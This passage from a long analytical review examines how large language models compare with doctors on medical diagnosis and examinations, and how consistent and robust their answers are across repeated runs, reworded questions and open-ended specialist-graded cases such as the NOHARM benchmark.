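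The result is narrower than some of the publicity suggested. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to a press release that described the model as outperforming doctors in "emergency room decisions". The doctors and the model gave second opinions on paper and did not treat patients. Brodeur and colleagues also point out that emergency doctors mostly decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately.

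Another of their experiments compared o1-preview with attendings and residents on 20 teaching cases, each in four parts. The model earned a perfect score for written clinical reasoning in 78 of 80 responses, compared with 28 of 80 for attendings and 16 of 72 for residents. The scale measures how fully the reasoning is set out, which suits a language model because it can write at length without fatigue. On the same cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than either group at listing the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

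o1-preview again had a large lead on five cases about how to manage a patient, with a median score of 89%, against 42% for GPT-4 and 34% for physicians with conventional resources. On six older diagnostic cases, which have never been public, it scored about 20 points higher than physicians, but the difference was just short of statistical significance.

Together, these results show that the 15.8-point lead Takita and colleagues found for experts is a poor guide to models from late 2024 onwards, at least for diagnosis from text. They don't measure how much the gap has changed, because the studies used different cases and doctors.

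### A system built around models

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports an even wider gap. A system called MAI-DxO got 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* right, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

These results come from MAI-DxO, which runs several AI agents as a panel of doctors, rather than from a model given a single zero-shot prompt. According to Park (2026), in the Korean report *Better Than a Doctor*, the agents each propose diagnoses, debate and check them, and weigh what a test would reveal against its cost. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier version of the method. The researchers turned 304 published cases into step-by-step encounters in which a human or machine diagnostician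 must ask questions, order tests and decide when to stop. A separate language model has the case file and provides only the information requested.

The panel uses off-the-shelf models, and its 2025 version raised their accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points. In the Ukrainian report *Microsoft Says Its AI Outperforms Doctors' Diagnoses in Complex Cases*, Syzov (2026) attributes much of the later improvement to stronger underlying models, with the best results from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This counts in favour of general-purpose models, because nobody had to retrain them for medicine. But a doctor who pastes a case into a chatbot gets one model's reply, without the panel, and should expect accuracy below 83%.

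The comparison also has no senior level in the usual sense, because the physicians were generalists working alone on cases that normally go to specialists or to a team. Park reports that generalists without references scored 22%, so MAI-DxO's lead is 61 points over them and 47 points over generalists who could look things up. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish what would have happened to patients.

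### How results scatter when the model stays the same

Studies of this kind report a difference, D, between a model's score and the clinicians' score. If someone collects many such differences and asks how widely they scatter, the answer depends on three things:

Var(D) = Var(model) + Var(clinicians) − 2 Cov(model, clinicians)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The covariance is positive when the model tends to do better on the tests where the clinicians do better.

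In an invented example, five hospitals each compare the same model with junior, intermediate and senior doctors. The model scores 80% every time. The junior groups all score 70% and the intermediate groups all score 78%, but the senior groups' scores vary between hospitals.

| Hospital | Model | Senior group | Model minus junior | Model minus intermediate | Model minus senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
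| A | 80 | 72 | +10 | +2 | +8 |
| B | 80 | 78 | +10 | +2 | +2 |
| C | 80 | 84 | +10 | +2 | −4 |
| D | 80 | 90 | +10 | +2 | −10 |
| E | 80 | 96 | +10 | +2 | −16 |

The model's score never changes, so its variance and its covariance with anything else are zero. The last column's variance of 90 (a standard deviation of 9.5 points) therefore comes entirely from the senior groups. On a violin plot, the junior and intermediate shapes would shrink to flat lines while the senior shape would stretch from +8 to −16, and a reader could easily conclude that the model becomes erratic at senior level.

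The two attendings in Boston also differed from each other, by 5 points at triage and 9 points at the later stages, on the same patients. At the second stage, o1 was therefore 11 points ahead of one and 20 points ahead of the other. Brodeur and colleagues also compared GPT-4 and o1-preview with 553 clinicians (residents, attendings, nurse practitioners and physician assistants) who had estimated the probability of disease in five primary care cases. The clinicians' estimates varied substantially more than either model's.

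Small groups make these comparisons less reliable. If individual seniors' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of three seniors will have a standard deviation of 5.8 points from one study to the next (10 ÷ √3), and the average of thirty will have one of 1.8. The breast cancer study had three doctors per level, and the Boston experiment had two in all. Senior doctors' time is expensive, so senior groups may well be the smallest, though this is a guess. In *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?*, Takahashi, von Liechti and Tarshizi (2025) consider studies of this kind to have too little data to show that physicians are inferior to models. The lack of data also limits claims that seniors are superior.

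### An examination with an attending and a chief

The covariance can matter as much as the clinicians' own variance. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides real data on it. In March and April 2026, the researchers gave ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok-4 the 125 questions of a Chinese qualifying examination in prenatal ultrasound, zero-shot, with one attempt each. An attending with five to eight years' experience and an intermediate professional title took the same examination, as did a chief physician with more than 15 years' experience and a senior title.

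Overall, the chief answered 112 questions correctly, the models 105 to 107 and the attending 100, and the differences were not significant. Results were less even across the five question formats. The models' column in the table shows the average of all three models.

| Format | Questions | Models | Attending | Chief | Models minus attending | Models minus chief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 21 | 92% | 90% | 90% | +2 | +2 |
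| Clinical vignettes | 20 | 63% | 65% | 95% | −2 | −32 |
| Sequential sets | 47 | 92% | 77% | 94% | +16 | −1 |
| Matching | 16 | 98% | 94% | 94% | +4 | +4 |
| Several correct answers | 21 | 71% | 81% | 71% | −10 | 0 |

Across the five formats, the models' scores have a variance of 227, the attending's 132 and the chief's 98. The chief was the steadier doctor, yet the models' results scatter more widely against the chief:

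- Against the attending: 227 + 132 − 275 = 84, a standard deviation of 9 points.
- Against the chief: 227 + 98 − 106 = 219, a standard deviation of 15 points.

The last term in each sum accounts for the difference. Both the attending and the models did badly on the clinical vignettes, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the variation. No variation cancels in the comparison with the chief, who did very well on them.

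This is the strongest support for the survey's pattern in any of these studies, and here some of the scatter comes from the models, which were much weaker on vignettes than on matching questions. A plausible explanation is that models and mid-career doctors find the same things difficult, and long experience helps with those things. But the evidence comes from only one doctor at each level and 20 vignettes. Without the vignettes, the models would scatter less against the chief than against the attending.

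Guo and colleagues write that the chief did significantly better on the vignettes than every other test-taker, but their p-value of 0.016 comes from a test of all five together. The chief got 19 right and Grok-4 got 14. An exact McNemar test, which uses only the questions that only one of the two got right, can't produce a p-value below 0.06 from a gap of five.

The sequential sets are closer to ordinary practice because their questions are linked and the clinical information changes along the way, although every question still had a fixed correct answer. On these sets, the models did as well as the chief, and Grok-4 did significantly better than the attending.

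A script concordance test does not have that requirement. The examinee reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, receives one new finding, and decides how much more or less likely it makes the diagnosis, usually on a five-point scale. The marks for each answer depend on how many members of an expert panel chose it. If nine of fifteen members choose "less likely" and six choose "much less likely", the first answer earns a full mark and the second earns six-ninths of a mark. The test suits comparisons between levels of seniority because it rewards judgement where experts disagree, which is where experience should matter most. It also favours senior clinicians by design, since they resemble the panel members. A model that scored below them might be reasoning badly, or it might be reasoning well in a way that few panel members shared.

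### Who counts as senior

The labels themselves add scatter, because they don't refer to the same people from one study to the next.

| Source | Junior | Intermediate | Senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takita and colleagues | Trainees and residents | No such group | Everyone past residency |
| Jiang and colleagues | Residents, 1–5 years | Fellows, 5–10 years | Attendings, over 10 years |
| Guo and colleagues | None | Attending, 5–8 years | Chief, over 15 years |
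| Brodeur and colleagues (emergency cases) | None | None | Two attendings |

Guo and colleagues classify attendings as intermediate, but Jiang and colleagues classify them as senior. Takita and colleagues' definition would count the attendings in both studies as experts, along with Jiang and colleagues' fellows. If the survey sorted its studies by job title, its intermediate and senior groups probably overlap.

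Seniority also counts for less outside a doctor's own field. Takita and colleagues list a study by Pillai and Pillai, on two rare inherited inflammatory diseases, as a comparison with experts. They give the same label to a study of eye cases. Shan and colleagues describe the human comparator in the first study as one certified internist and those in the second as cornea specialists. A model could easily beat the internist and lose to the cornea specialists without being any better at rare diseases than at eye cases. Microsoft's generalists and the generalist physicians in NOHARM, a benchmark of open-ended patient cases, were in the same position as the internist.

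This problem affects comparisons with senior clinicians most. Residents and students are still learning the common core of medicine, so one group of them is fairly similar to another. Senior doctors have spent decades specializing in different fields, and their scores depend heavily on whether the test covers their specialty. That alone could produce a violin plot with a narrow range of scores for intermediate clinicians and a wide range for senior ones.

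### The claim about intermediate clinicians

The survey's claim that performance is most consistent at intermediate level might accurately describe the results it collected, but it doesn't hold as a claim about the models. Takita and colleagues have no intermediate group, and their interval is narrower for experts (23 points, from 11 studies) than for non-experts (30 points, from nine). Such an interval measures uncertainty about an average rather than the spread of individual results, but it gives no sign that performance is less consistent at senior level. In the breast cancer study, the models beat the intermediate doctors more clearly than any other group. Only the prenatal examination fits the claim, and its result comes from 20 questions and two people.

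Hospitals therefore have no good reason to trust a model more with a mid-career doctor's work than with a junior or senior doctor's. There is better evidence that models have improved over time. Models up to mid-2024 did worse than specialists on average, while o1 did better than two attendings at diagnosis from written records.

A fair test of consistency would give the same cases to dozens of doctors at each level, all working in their own specialty, and would run each model many times. Jiang and colleagues did ask each of their 50 questions three times. ChatGPT-4o gave the same answer every time on 48 of them, and Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on all 50. The models' variation between runs contributed very little to those results, although yes-or-no questions leave little room for it.

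## Asking the same question again, or in other words

Suppose two models each score 90% on a multiple-choice test. Model A gets the same 90% of questions right in every run and always picks the same wrong option on the rest. In each run, Model B has a 90% chance of answering any given question correctly. Telling the models apart requires running the test more than once.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
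|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in one run | 90% | 90% |
| Same answer in two runs | 100% | about 81% |
| Right in all five runs | 90% | 59% |
| Right in all ten runs | 90% | 35% |
| Right by majority vote over five runs | 90% | 99% |

Model B's figures assume that its runs are independent, so the chance of five right answers out of five is 0.9⁵. A majority vote takes the most common answer, which is certain to be right if at least three of the five are. For model B, the probabilities of five, four and three right answers add up to 0.590 + 0.328 + 0.073 = 0.991.

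Voting therefore removes nearly all of model B's errors and none of model A's. Someone who asks only once runs the same risk of error with either model. A hospital might still prefer model A if it wants two patients with the same problem to get the same advice.

Most repetition studies use one of the measures in the table. Agreement between runs measures only consistency. Some researchers convert it to kappa, which corrects for chance agreement: (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). The share of questions right in every run combines accuracy with consistency, but it falls as the number of runs rises, so the same model will score higher in a study with three runs than in one with ten. HealthBench, a benchmark of open-ended health conversations, has a similar measure, the worst score among k answers.

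Total scores are a poor measure of consistency. *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology* practice exam, a study of models from 2023 and earlier, includes five attempts by GPT-3.5 at the same 335 questions. The model changed between 21% and 33% of its answers from one attempt to the next, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so its score stayed between 201 and 208.

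### Repeated examination questions

Two real models come fairly close to A and B. Gürses and Ceylan (2026) gave 11 models 100 Turkish anatomy questions written for physiotherapy students. They ran the test three times in August and September 2025, at least 12 hours apart, on the developers' websites with default settings and web search turned off. Grok-3 and DeepSeek-R1 each gave 273 right answers out of 300, but their errors were distributed differently.

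| Model | Right all three times | Same wrong answer all three times | Answers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 Thinking | 98 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93 | 2 | 5 |
| Grok-3 | 89 | 6 | 5 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 85 | 9 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83 | 2 | 15 |
| Grok-4 | 68 | 3 | 29 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 29 | 9 | 62 |

DeepSeek-R1 resembles model B. The counts imply that it gave the correct answer in most of its three runs on 92 to 95 of the 100 questions, compared with 90 to 92 for Grok-3. This difference is small, given so few runs and questions. The two models have identical accuracy, so it comes entirely from how their errors are spread across the questions.

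The poor results for Grok-4 and the basic ChatGPT-5 are probably due to the researchers pasting all 100 questions into one prompt. ChatGPT-5's accuracy fell from 84% on the first 25 questions to 29% on the last 25, and Grok-4's fell from 89% to 55%. Most of the other models changed by only a few points. A student who asks one anatomy question at a time would probably get much steadier answers.

Consistency also depends on the format of the question. *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* tested ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek-V3.2 on thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder. When a question had one correct option, the models repeated their answer 93% to 95% of the time. When several options could be correct, this fell to between 72% and 84%. Part of the drop occurs because the model has to repeat several decisions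 instead of one. If it accepts or rejects each of five options, and each decision is 96% stable, the whole answer stays the same only 82% of the time (0.96⁵).

Other single-answer tests give similar figures. In *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, researchers resubmitted 170 oral surgery questions to each of six models. Consistency ranged from 86.5% for Gemini-Flash to 95.9% for o3. So a fairly recent commercial model changes its answer to perhaps one multiple-choice question in twenty when asked again, though some change more often.

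Small models that a hospital can run on its own computers are less steady. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, from September 2025, put 1,273 five-option questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the US licensing examination, to such models ten times. It counted an answer as consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times. The table compares three general-purpose models with versions that other developers had fine-tuned on medical text, all at a temperature of 0.7. (Some of the published figures for 0.3 contradict one another.)

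| Base model and medical version | Consistent: base | Consistent: medical | Right when consistent: base | Right when consistent: medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MedLlama3 | 39% | 89% | 49% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Bio-Medical-Llama-3 | 70% | 60% | 58% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, BioMistral | 58% | 34% | 24% | 20% |

The medically fine-tuned version was more than twice as consistent as the original in one pair of models, but less consistent in two other pairs. BioMistral's consistent answers were right no more often than random guesses, which would be right 20% of the time. Both versions in a fourth pair, built on the original Llama, scored below 30%.

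Model size seems to affect consistency more than medical training does. Three larger models (roughly 50 to 70 billion parameters, compared with 2 to 8 billion for the small ones) answered 96% to 99% of questions consistently at a temperature of 0.3. However, that test covered general knowledge, and the larger models weren't tested on MedQA.

All these models had to answer with a letter immediately. A reasoning model works through the question at length first, which gives repeated runs more chances to diverge. *Comparative evaluation of radiological anatomy knowledge and accuracy* offers some support for the idea that this makes answers less consistent. On radiographs, the agreement between ChatGPT-5's repeated answers fell from a kappa of 0.70 in normal mode to 0.54 in thinking mode. But ChatGPT-5 Thinking was the most consistent model on the Turkish text questions, so reasoning doesn't always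 have this effect.

### Written answers and hospital orders

A patient usually gets a paragraph rather than a multiple-choice letter, and the wording of that paragraph almost always changes when the question is repeated. In *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) asked four small open models and GPT-4.1-nano 100 consumer health questions, ten times each, at a temperature of 0.2. Depending on the model and the question set, 76% to 99% of the answers were unique.

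To check whether the meaning changed too, Buskila used BERTScore, which compares texts through a language model's internal representation of their words. Answers to the same question had an average similarity of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 means identical. Buskila concludes that the models mostly repeated the same content in different words. For example, ten answers about afibrinogenemia, a rare bleeding disorder, were all worded differently but had a similarity of 0.98 and received nearly full marks when graded by another model.

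However, this measure gives high scores even to poor matches. When Buskila used it to compare the models' answers with the reference answers, every model scored 0.84 or 0.85, even though the judge's average marks ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. A similarity of 0.95 therefore doesn't rule out a change in a crucial word. "Reduce the warfarin dose" and "increase the warfarin dose" would get a high similarity score.

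Across repeated runs, a model's actions are easier to compare than paragraphs it writes. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps with software tools, in a simulated hospital record system. The agents could look up a patient and then order tests, medicines or referrals. Each of 50 tasks ran five times with identical inputs. The models were Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to fit on a single consumer graphics card.

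At a temperature of 0.7, Llama placed at least one order in 43 of the tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks, it placed an order in some runs and none in others. In 28, the orders it did place differed between runs in clinical content, such as the test code, a recorded value or, in three tasks, the dose. Qwen's orders differed less often, in 10 of 20 tasks at a temperature of 0.7 and in 3 of 20 at 0.05.

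The benchmark's pass-or-fail verdict missed much of this variation. In 22 of Llama's 43 tasks, the orders differed across the five runs but the verdict stayed the same. In nearly all of these tasks, the agent failed every run, but in different ways. When an agent passed a task in all five runs, its orders were never clinically different.

These agents were weak, with pass rates between 18% and 31%, and Bellibatlu and colleagues don't expect their rates to hold for other models. A stronger model might vary far less. The method of comparing the orders themselves does carry over, because an average score would never show that a patient's referral went missing in one run out of five.

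### Models that vary less than doctors

In one comparison, models answered more consistently than physicians. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) reused a 2017 survey of 137 primary care physicians. They had rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to discuss each of about a dozen preventive services with two invented patients. Seven models, most of them small or fast versions from 2025, took the same survey 137 times each, playing a doctor of a different age, sex and type of practice each time.

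Across the four scenarios, the models' ratings had a median standard deviation of 0.40 to 0.55 points, compared with 0.77 to 1.39 for the physicians. But the physicians were 137 people with different training and habits, while each set of model ratings came from one model given 137 descriptions. A fair comparison would be with one physician answering repeatedly, whose ratings might vary very little. The result still suggests that patients who consult the same chatbot would get more uniform advice than patients who see different doctors.

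Uniform advice isn't necessarily better. Physicians disagreed about whether to discuss diet, exercise and weight in a short visit, and 38% rated these services as likely topics, compared with only 9% of the simulated doctors. If the lower rate is a mistake, it would affect nearly every user of these models, whereas a patient seeing a human doctor would have a reasonable chance of getting one who raises the subject.

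### Changing the question but not the answer

A model can repeat itself perfectly and still fail a robustness test, in which researchers reword or rearrange the question.

Translating a question is a demanding test of whether rewording changes a model's answer. *Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers* includes a question about the volume of fluid used to flush epinephrine through a newborn's line. DeepSeek answered incorrectly in all three English runs and correctly in all three Chinese runs. ChatGPT was correct in all three English runs but wrong in two of the three Chinese runs. Repeating the question only in English would not have shown that DeepSeek's error depended on the language.

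The same study reports very high agreement between runs, but at least one figure can't be correct. DeepSeek scored 71%, 86% and 76% on a short quiz, so its answers agreed in at most about 90% of comparisons between runs. The published kappa is 0.95, but kappa can't exceed the observed agreement.

Layout seems to matter less. Avnat and colleagues wrote the instructions for their preventive care survey as a paragraph, as bullet points and as a mix of the two, and got similar clinical results.

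Answer options have more influence. Liévin and colleagues found a preference for options C and D in InstructGPT, a much older model, but newer models still gain a great deal from seeing the options. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the correct option with "none of the other answers". A model can still find the answer if it can rule out the remaining options, but not if it merely links a type of case with a familiar phrase, because that phrase is gone. The change also makes the question harder by requiring elimination, so people should take the altered test too.

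In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal (*From Small to Large*, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen 3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 2,576 questions from three medical benchmarks, first with answer options and then without. Claude Sonnet 5 marked the free-text answers, and a human expert who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with 49. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. Every model lost at least 24 percentage points, and the two models trained for medicine lost the most, at 40 and 38 points.

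Some of this loss probably reflects the question format, since many examination questions ask which of the following statements is true, and nobody can answer that without the statements. The loss still matters because patients don't supply a list of possible answers, and even GPT-5.6 Luna, the best model without options, lost heavily.

Nananukul and Kejriwal also showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question, which the best models did about a quarter of the time. Models scored 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct than on those they couldn't when the options were visible, and 14.5 points higher when the options were hidden, so hiding the options reduced accuracy less on the questions they could reconstruct. This may be because the models remembered the test, but easy questions with distinctive options would produce the same pattern.

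Irrelevant details also affect accuracy. In *MedPAIR*, Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) asked 36 medical trainees to mark each sentence in a set of patient cases as highly relevant, slightly relevant or irrelevant. They then gave models the same 1,300 questions with only the highly relevant sentences. These are the results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Source of questions | Full case | Relevant sentences only |
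|---|---|---|
| MMLU medical questions | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| JAMA clinical cases | 68.5% | 78.7% |
| MedBullets | 74.5% | 84.1% |
| MedXpertQA | 16.4% | 41.2% |

Accuracy, weighted by the number of questions, rose from 60.7% to 73.0%. The paper gives the starting figure as 39.3%, but that is the share of questions GPT-4o got wrong.

The gain may overstate how badly details distract the model. The labels came from trainees who had already chosen the right answer, so the sentences they kept tend to point towards it, and removing the rest is partly a hint. Adding irrelevant sentences to a clean case would test distraction more directly.

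The sentences that trainees discarded were often about the patient's medicines, allergies, travel or social history. Such details are distractions in many exam questions, but for the woman prescribed an antibiotic, the warfarin in her medication list is the most important fact in the record. A model therefore can't become safer simply by ignoring this kind of information.

### Whether harder fields give less consistent answers

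Models will almost inevitably be somewhat less consistent in difficult fields. If a model gets a question right every time, its answer doesn't vary, so answers can vary more in subjects where it makes more errors. To show that the discipline itself also affects consistency, researchers would have to compare subjects in which the model is equally accurate.

*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* makes the closest available comparison, between general knowledge and medicine. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama 3 8B Instruct answered 62% of general questions consistently and 70% of medical ones, although it was less accurate on the medical ones. IBM's Granite 3.2 8B Instruct was more consistent on general questions (60%) than on medical ones (51%). These opposite results are no evidence that medicine as a whole makes models less consistent.

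None of these studies compares consistency across medical disciplines under the same conditions. The anatomy, thalassemia and oral surgery tests used different models, formats and numbers of runs, so the small differences between their results can't be attributed to the subject.

Stelling, Brink and colleagues (2026) ran ten models five times through 50 questions from a European fellowship examination in nuclear medicine. This design measures consistency at specialist level well, but testing whether consistency falls as the level rises would also require student and licensing questions from the same field.

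The evidence about difficult trade-offs is slightly better. In the preventive care survey, both the models' and the physicians' ratings varied more when the imaginary doctor had only five minutes for prevention than when the visit lasted 40 minutes. This fits the earlier inference that answers vary most when several choices are defensible, which could happen in any discipline and at any level of expertise.

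### Disagreement as a warning of error

When a user repeats a question, the model draws its answer from the same probabilities. If "no change to the warfarin dose" has a probability of 99%, the model will give that advice almost every time, even if it is dangerous. Repetition can show that a model has several likely answers, but not that its most likely answer is wrong, because the outdated or missing knowledge behind the error is the same in every run.

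SuperGrok 4 is an extreme case of a model whose answers are stable but often wrong. In the study of radiographs, its kappa was above 0.94, which is excellent agreement, but it identified only 47% of structures correctly in normal mode.

The Turkish anatomy results allow a rough estimate of how well disagreement between a model's repeated answers warns of error. The estimate excludes Grok-4 and the basic ChatGPT-5, whose answers deteriorated over the long prompt. The other nine models each answered 100 questions three times. In 849 of the 900 cases, the model gave the same answer all three times, and that answer was right in 821 of them, or 97%. In the other 51 cases the answers varied, so at least one of the three had to be wrong. A single answer therefore had about a 3% chance of being wrong when all three agreed and at least a 33% chance when they didn't.

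Looking for disagreement between a model's repeated answers also misses many errors. In 28 (35%) of the 79 cases in which a model made at least one mistake, it gave the same wrong answer every time. Faulty answer keys probably don't explain this, because two anatomists independently checked the seven questions the models most often got wrong, and both chose the official answer to all seven.

A low temperature weakens the warning. The study tested Bio-Medical-Llama-3 on MedQA at two temperatures. When the model's answers to a question varied, the study counted the question as right if the correct option was among its most frequent answers.

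| Temperature | Consistent and right | Consistent and wrong | Varied, right by vote | Varied, wrong by vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 66% | 23% | 7% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 47% | 13% | 25% | 15% |

The model was wrong on 28% of questions at both temperatures. Disagreement among its answers would have flagged only about a fifth of these errors at 0.3 (5% of all questions), and just over half at 0.7 (15% of all questions). Lowering the temperature made the answers look more dependable without reducing errors. However, the higher temperature also caused many more false alarms, since the vote was right on 25% of all questions despite the disagreement.

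Asking several different models doesn't solve the problem, because they share many of the same gaps. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that a majority vote among twelve models scored 88.0%, no better than the best single model at 88.3%. The best possible group of four, chosen after the results were known, reached 89.4% and cost about three times as much. All twelve models missed the same 3.5% of the questions, roughly 108 of 3,076. If their errors were independent, they would have almost no misses in common, although some of the 108 questions may have wrong answer keys.

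Repeating a question is still worth the effort when someone can check the decision. If a chatbot gives two different answers about a warfarin interaction, the doctor should look it up before prescribing. If it gives the same answer five times, the doctor has learnt what the model will usually recommend, but needs another source to know whether that is safe.

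## Open-ended patient cases judged by specialists

A doctor who asks a model for help with a patient gets a few paragraphs of free text that may omit the most important action. Checking such an answer requires more than matching a multiple-choice letter to an answer key.

### Turning advice into a score

To score free-text answers, specialists list the actions a doctor might take in the case and rate each one for benefit and harm. A grader, usually another language model, then checks which of these actions the model's answer recommends.

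*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) develops this method in detail for a benchmark whose 2026 version has 1,100 tasks. Three physicians rate each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or above is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or below is an error of commission. Actions rated 4 to 6 are debatable. Errors are severe for actions rated 9 or 1 (weight 24), moderate for those rated 8 or 2 (weight 8), and mild for those rated 7 or 3 (weight 1).

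For the woman on warfarin, an invented list might look like this.

| Action | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Change the antibiotic, or check her clotting within days | 9 | 24 |
| Tell her which signs of bleeding to watch for | 8 | 8 |
| Send a urine sample for culture | 7 | 1 |
| Double the warfarin dose | 1 | 24 |

The main score, F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the weighted share of the answer's recommendations that the experts approved. Recall is the weighted share of the approved actions that the answer included. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

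| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the antibiotic and sends the culture | 100% | 76% | 86% |
| Recommends all four actions | 58% | 100% | 73% |
| Gives the bleeding advice and sends the culture | 100% | 27% | 43% |

The second answer could kill her, yet it scores 30 points more than the third, which contains nothing false and only leaves out the interaction. Both would count as severe errors, so the share of cases with a severe error, which Wu and colleagues report separately, is easier to interpret than F1.

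### A hundred electronic consultations

The cases in NOHARM began as electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist, who replies based on the patient's record. Wu and colleagues selected ten cases in each of ten specialties from 4,356 such exchanges in 2023 and 2024. The specialties were allergy, cardiology, dermatology, endocrinology, gastroenterology, hematology, infectious diseases, nephrology, neurology and pulmonology. They changed details to hide patients' identities. Specialists from other institutions adjusted the case or its recommendations 61% of the time, and all of them had to approve the result.

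Eight language models then proposed good and bad actions for every case. Physicians merged duplicates and checked the remaining 4,249 actions. Three raters judged each action, producing the benchmark's 12,747 expert ratings.

The main analysis covers 20 language models and four retrieval tools built for clinicians. Depending on the system, the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The retrieval tools had the lowest rates, so the 2.9% is presumably from one of them, and the best general-purpose model did somewhat worse. No patient received this advice, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as rates of injury in practice.

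Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any system's. Someone who does nothing makes every possible error of omission, so a severe omission was possible in only about 37 of the 100 cases. More than 80% of severe errors across all systems were omissions. If that share also holds for the weakest model, it left out a critical action in more than half of those cases (about 20 of 37).

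Errors of commission were rarer but could be serious. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested cautiously repeating the infusion after giving her steroids. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and urgently referring her to an allergist, and the grader found no errors in its answer.

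Some of the omissions are probably matters of style. The strict grader often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not treat as part of the question. But when Wu and colleagues excluded whole categories of action, including counselling, the ranking of the systems hardly changed.

A prompt that asked for complete recommendations raised the general-purpose models' scores but lowered the retrieval tools' scores, perhaps because the tools' developers had already built in their own instructions. The retrieval tools outscored the four best general-purpose models with every prompt, but *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2026) found the opposite.

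A second model can also add information the first one omitted. When a model reviewed a different model's answer, F1 rose by 2.6 points more than when it reviewed its own. The gain depended on a strong model doing the final review, and some combinations did worse than the best model alone.

### Ten cases per specialty

NOHARM has only ten cases in each of its ten specialties, too few to show how model performance differs between them. It scores every specialty by the same method, which helps comparison, but its main results combine all ten. If a model makes a severe error in one of ten cardiology cases, the 95% interval for its true severe-error rate runs from 2% to 40%, which includes the rates of both the best and the worst systems in the study.

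The benchmark also contains ten variants of each case, but they add less information than their number suggests. Specialists chose changes that should not affect the right recommendations, such as an extra item of medical history, so a model that fails on the original case tends to fail on its variants. The correlation between scores within a case, ρ, was 0.5 to 0.85. The usual adjustment divides the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each case. With m = 11, the 110 tasks in a specialty provide only as much information as 12 to 18 independent cases.

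The variants test robustness, and every model scored lower on them. The retrieval tools lost less than the general-purpose models. But Wu and colleagues plot the worst score among a growing number of variants, and that score would fall even if a model answered the same case each time and its answers varied at random. The decline therefore mixes poor robustness with poor consistency. A fair test would compare it with the decline over the same number of repeats of an unchanged case.

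### The same cases with 101 physicians

Wu and colleagues also gave the 100 original cases to 101 generalist physicians in the United States. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with a chat window to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The order varied, and the same grader scored all 606 plans against the same lists.

Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. Access was randomised, so it probably caused the improvement. The gap was wider between physicians who used AI and those who didn't, but this is weaker evidence because the two groups may also differ in skill or in the cases they found difficult.

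Physicians with AI still scored below the leading models working alone. When they used the assistant, they sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case, and they often left out appropriate actions it had suggested. Adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans would have raised their scores above the assistant's as well as their own actual scores, so the physicians and the assistant must have made partly different mistakes.

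The scoring may exaggerate the models' lead over physicians. A busy doctor might write "start treatment, recheck in two weeks" and take the counselling for granted, while a model can easily spell out every step. The physicians received nearly the same instructions about completeness as the models, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The scores also don't measure whether a doctor's shorter plan would lead to worse care.

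These physicians were also generalists answering questions meant for specialists, so a model that outperforms them could still do much worse than the cardiologist or neurologist they would have written to.

### HealthBench and the worst of several answers

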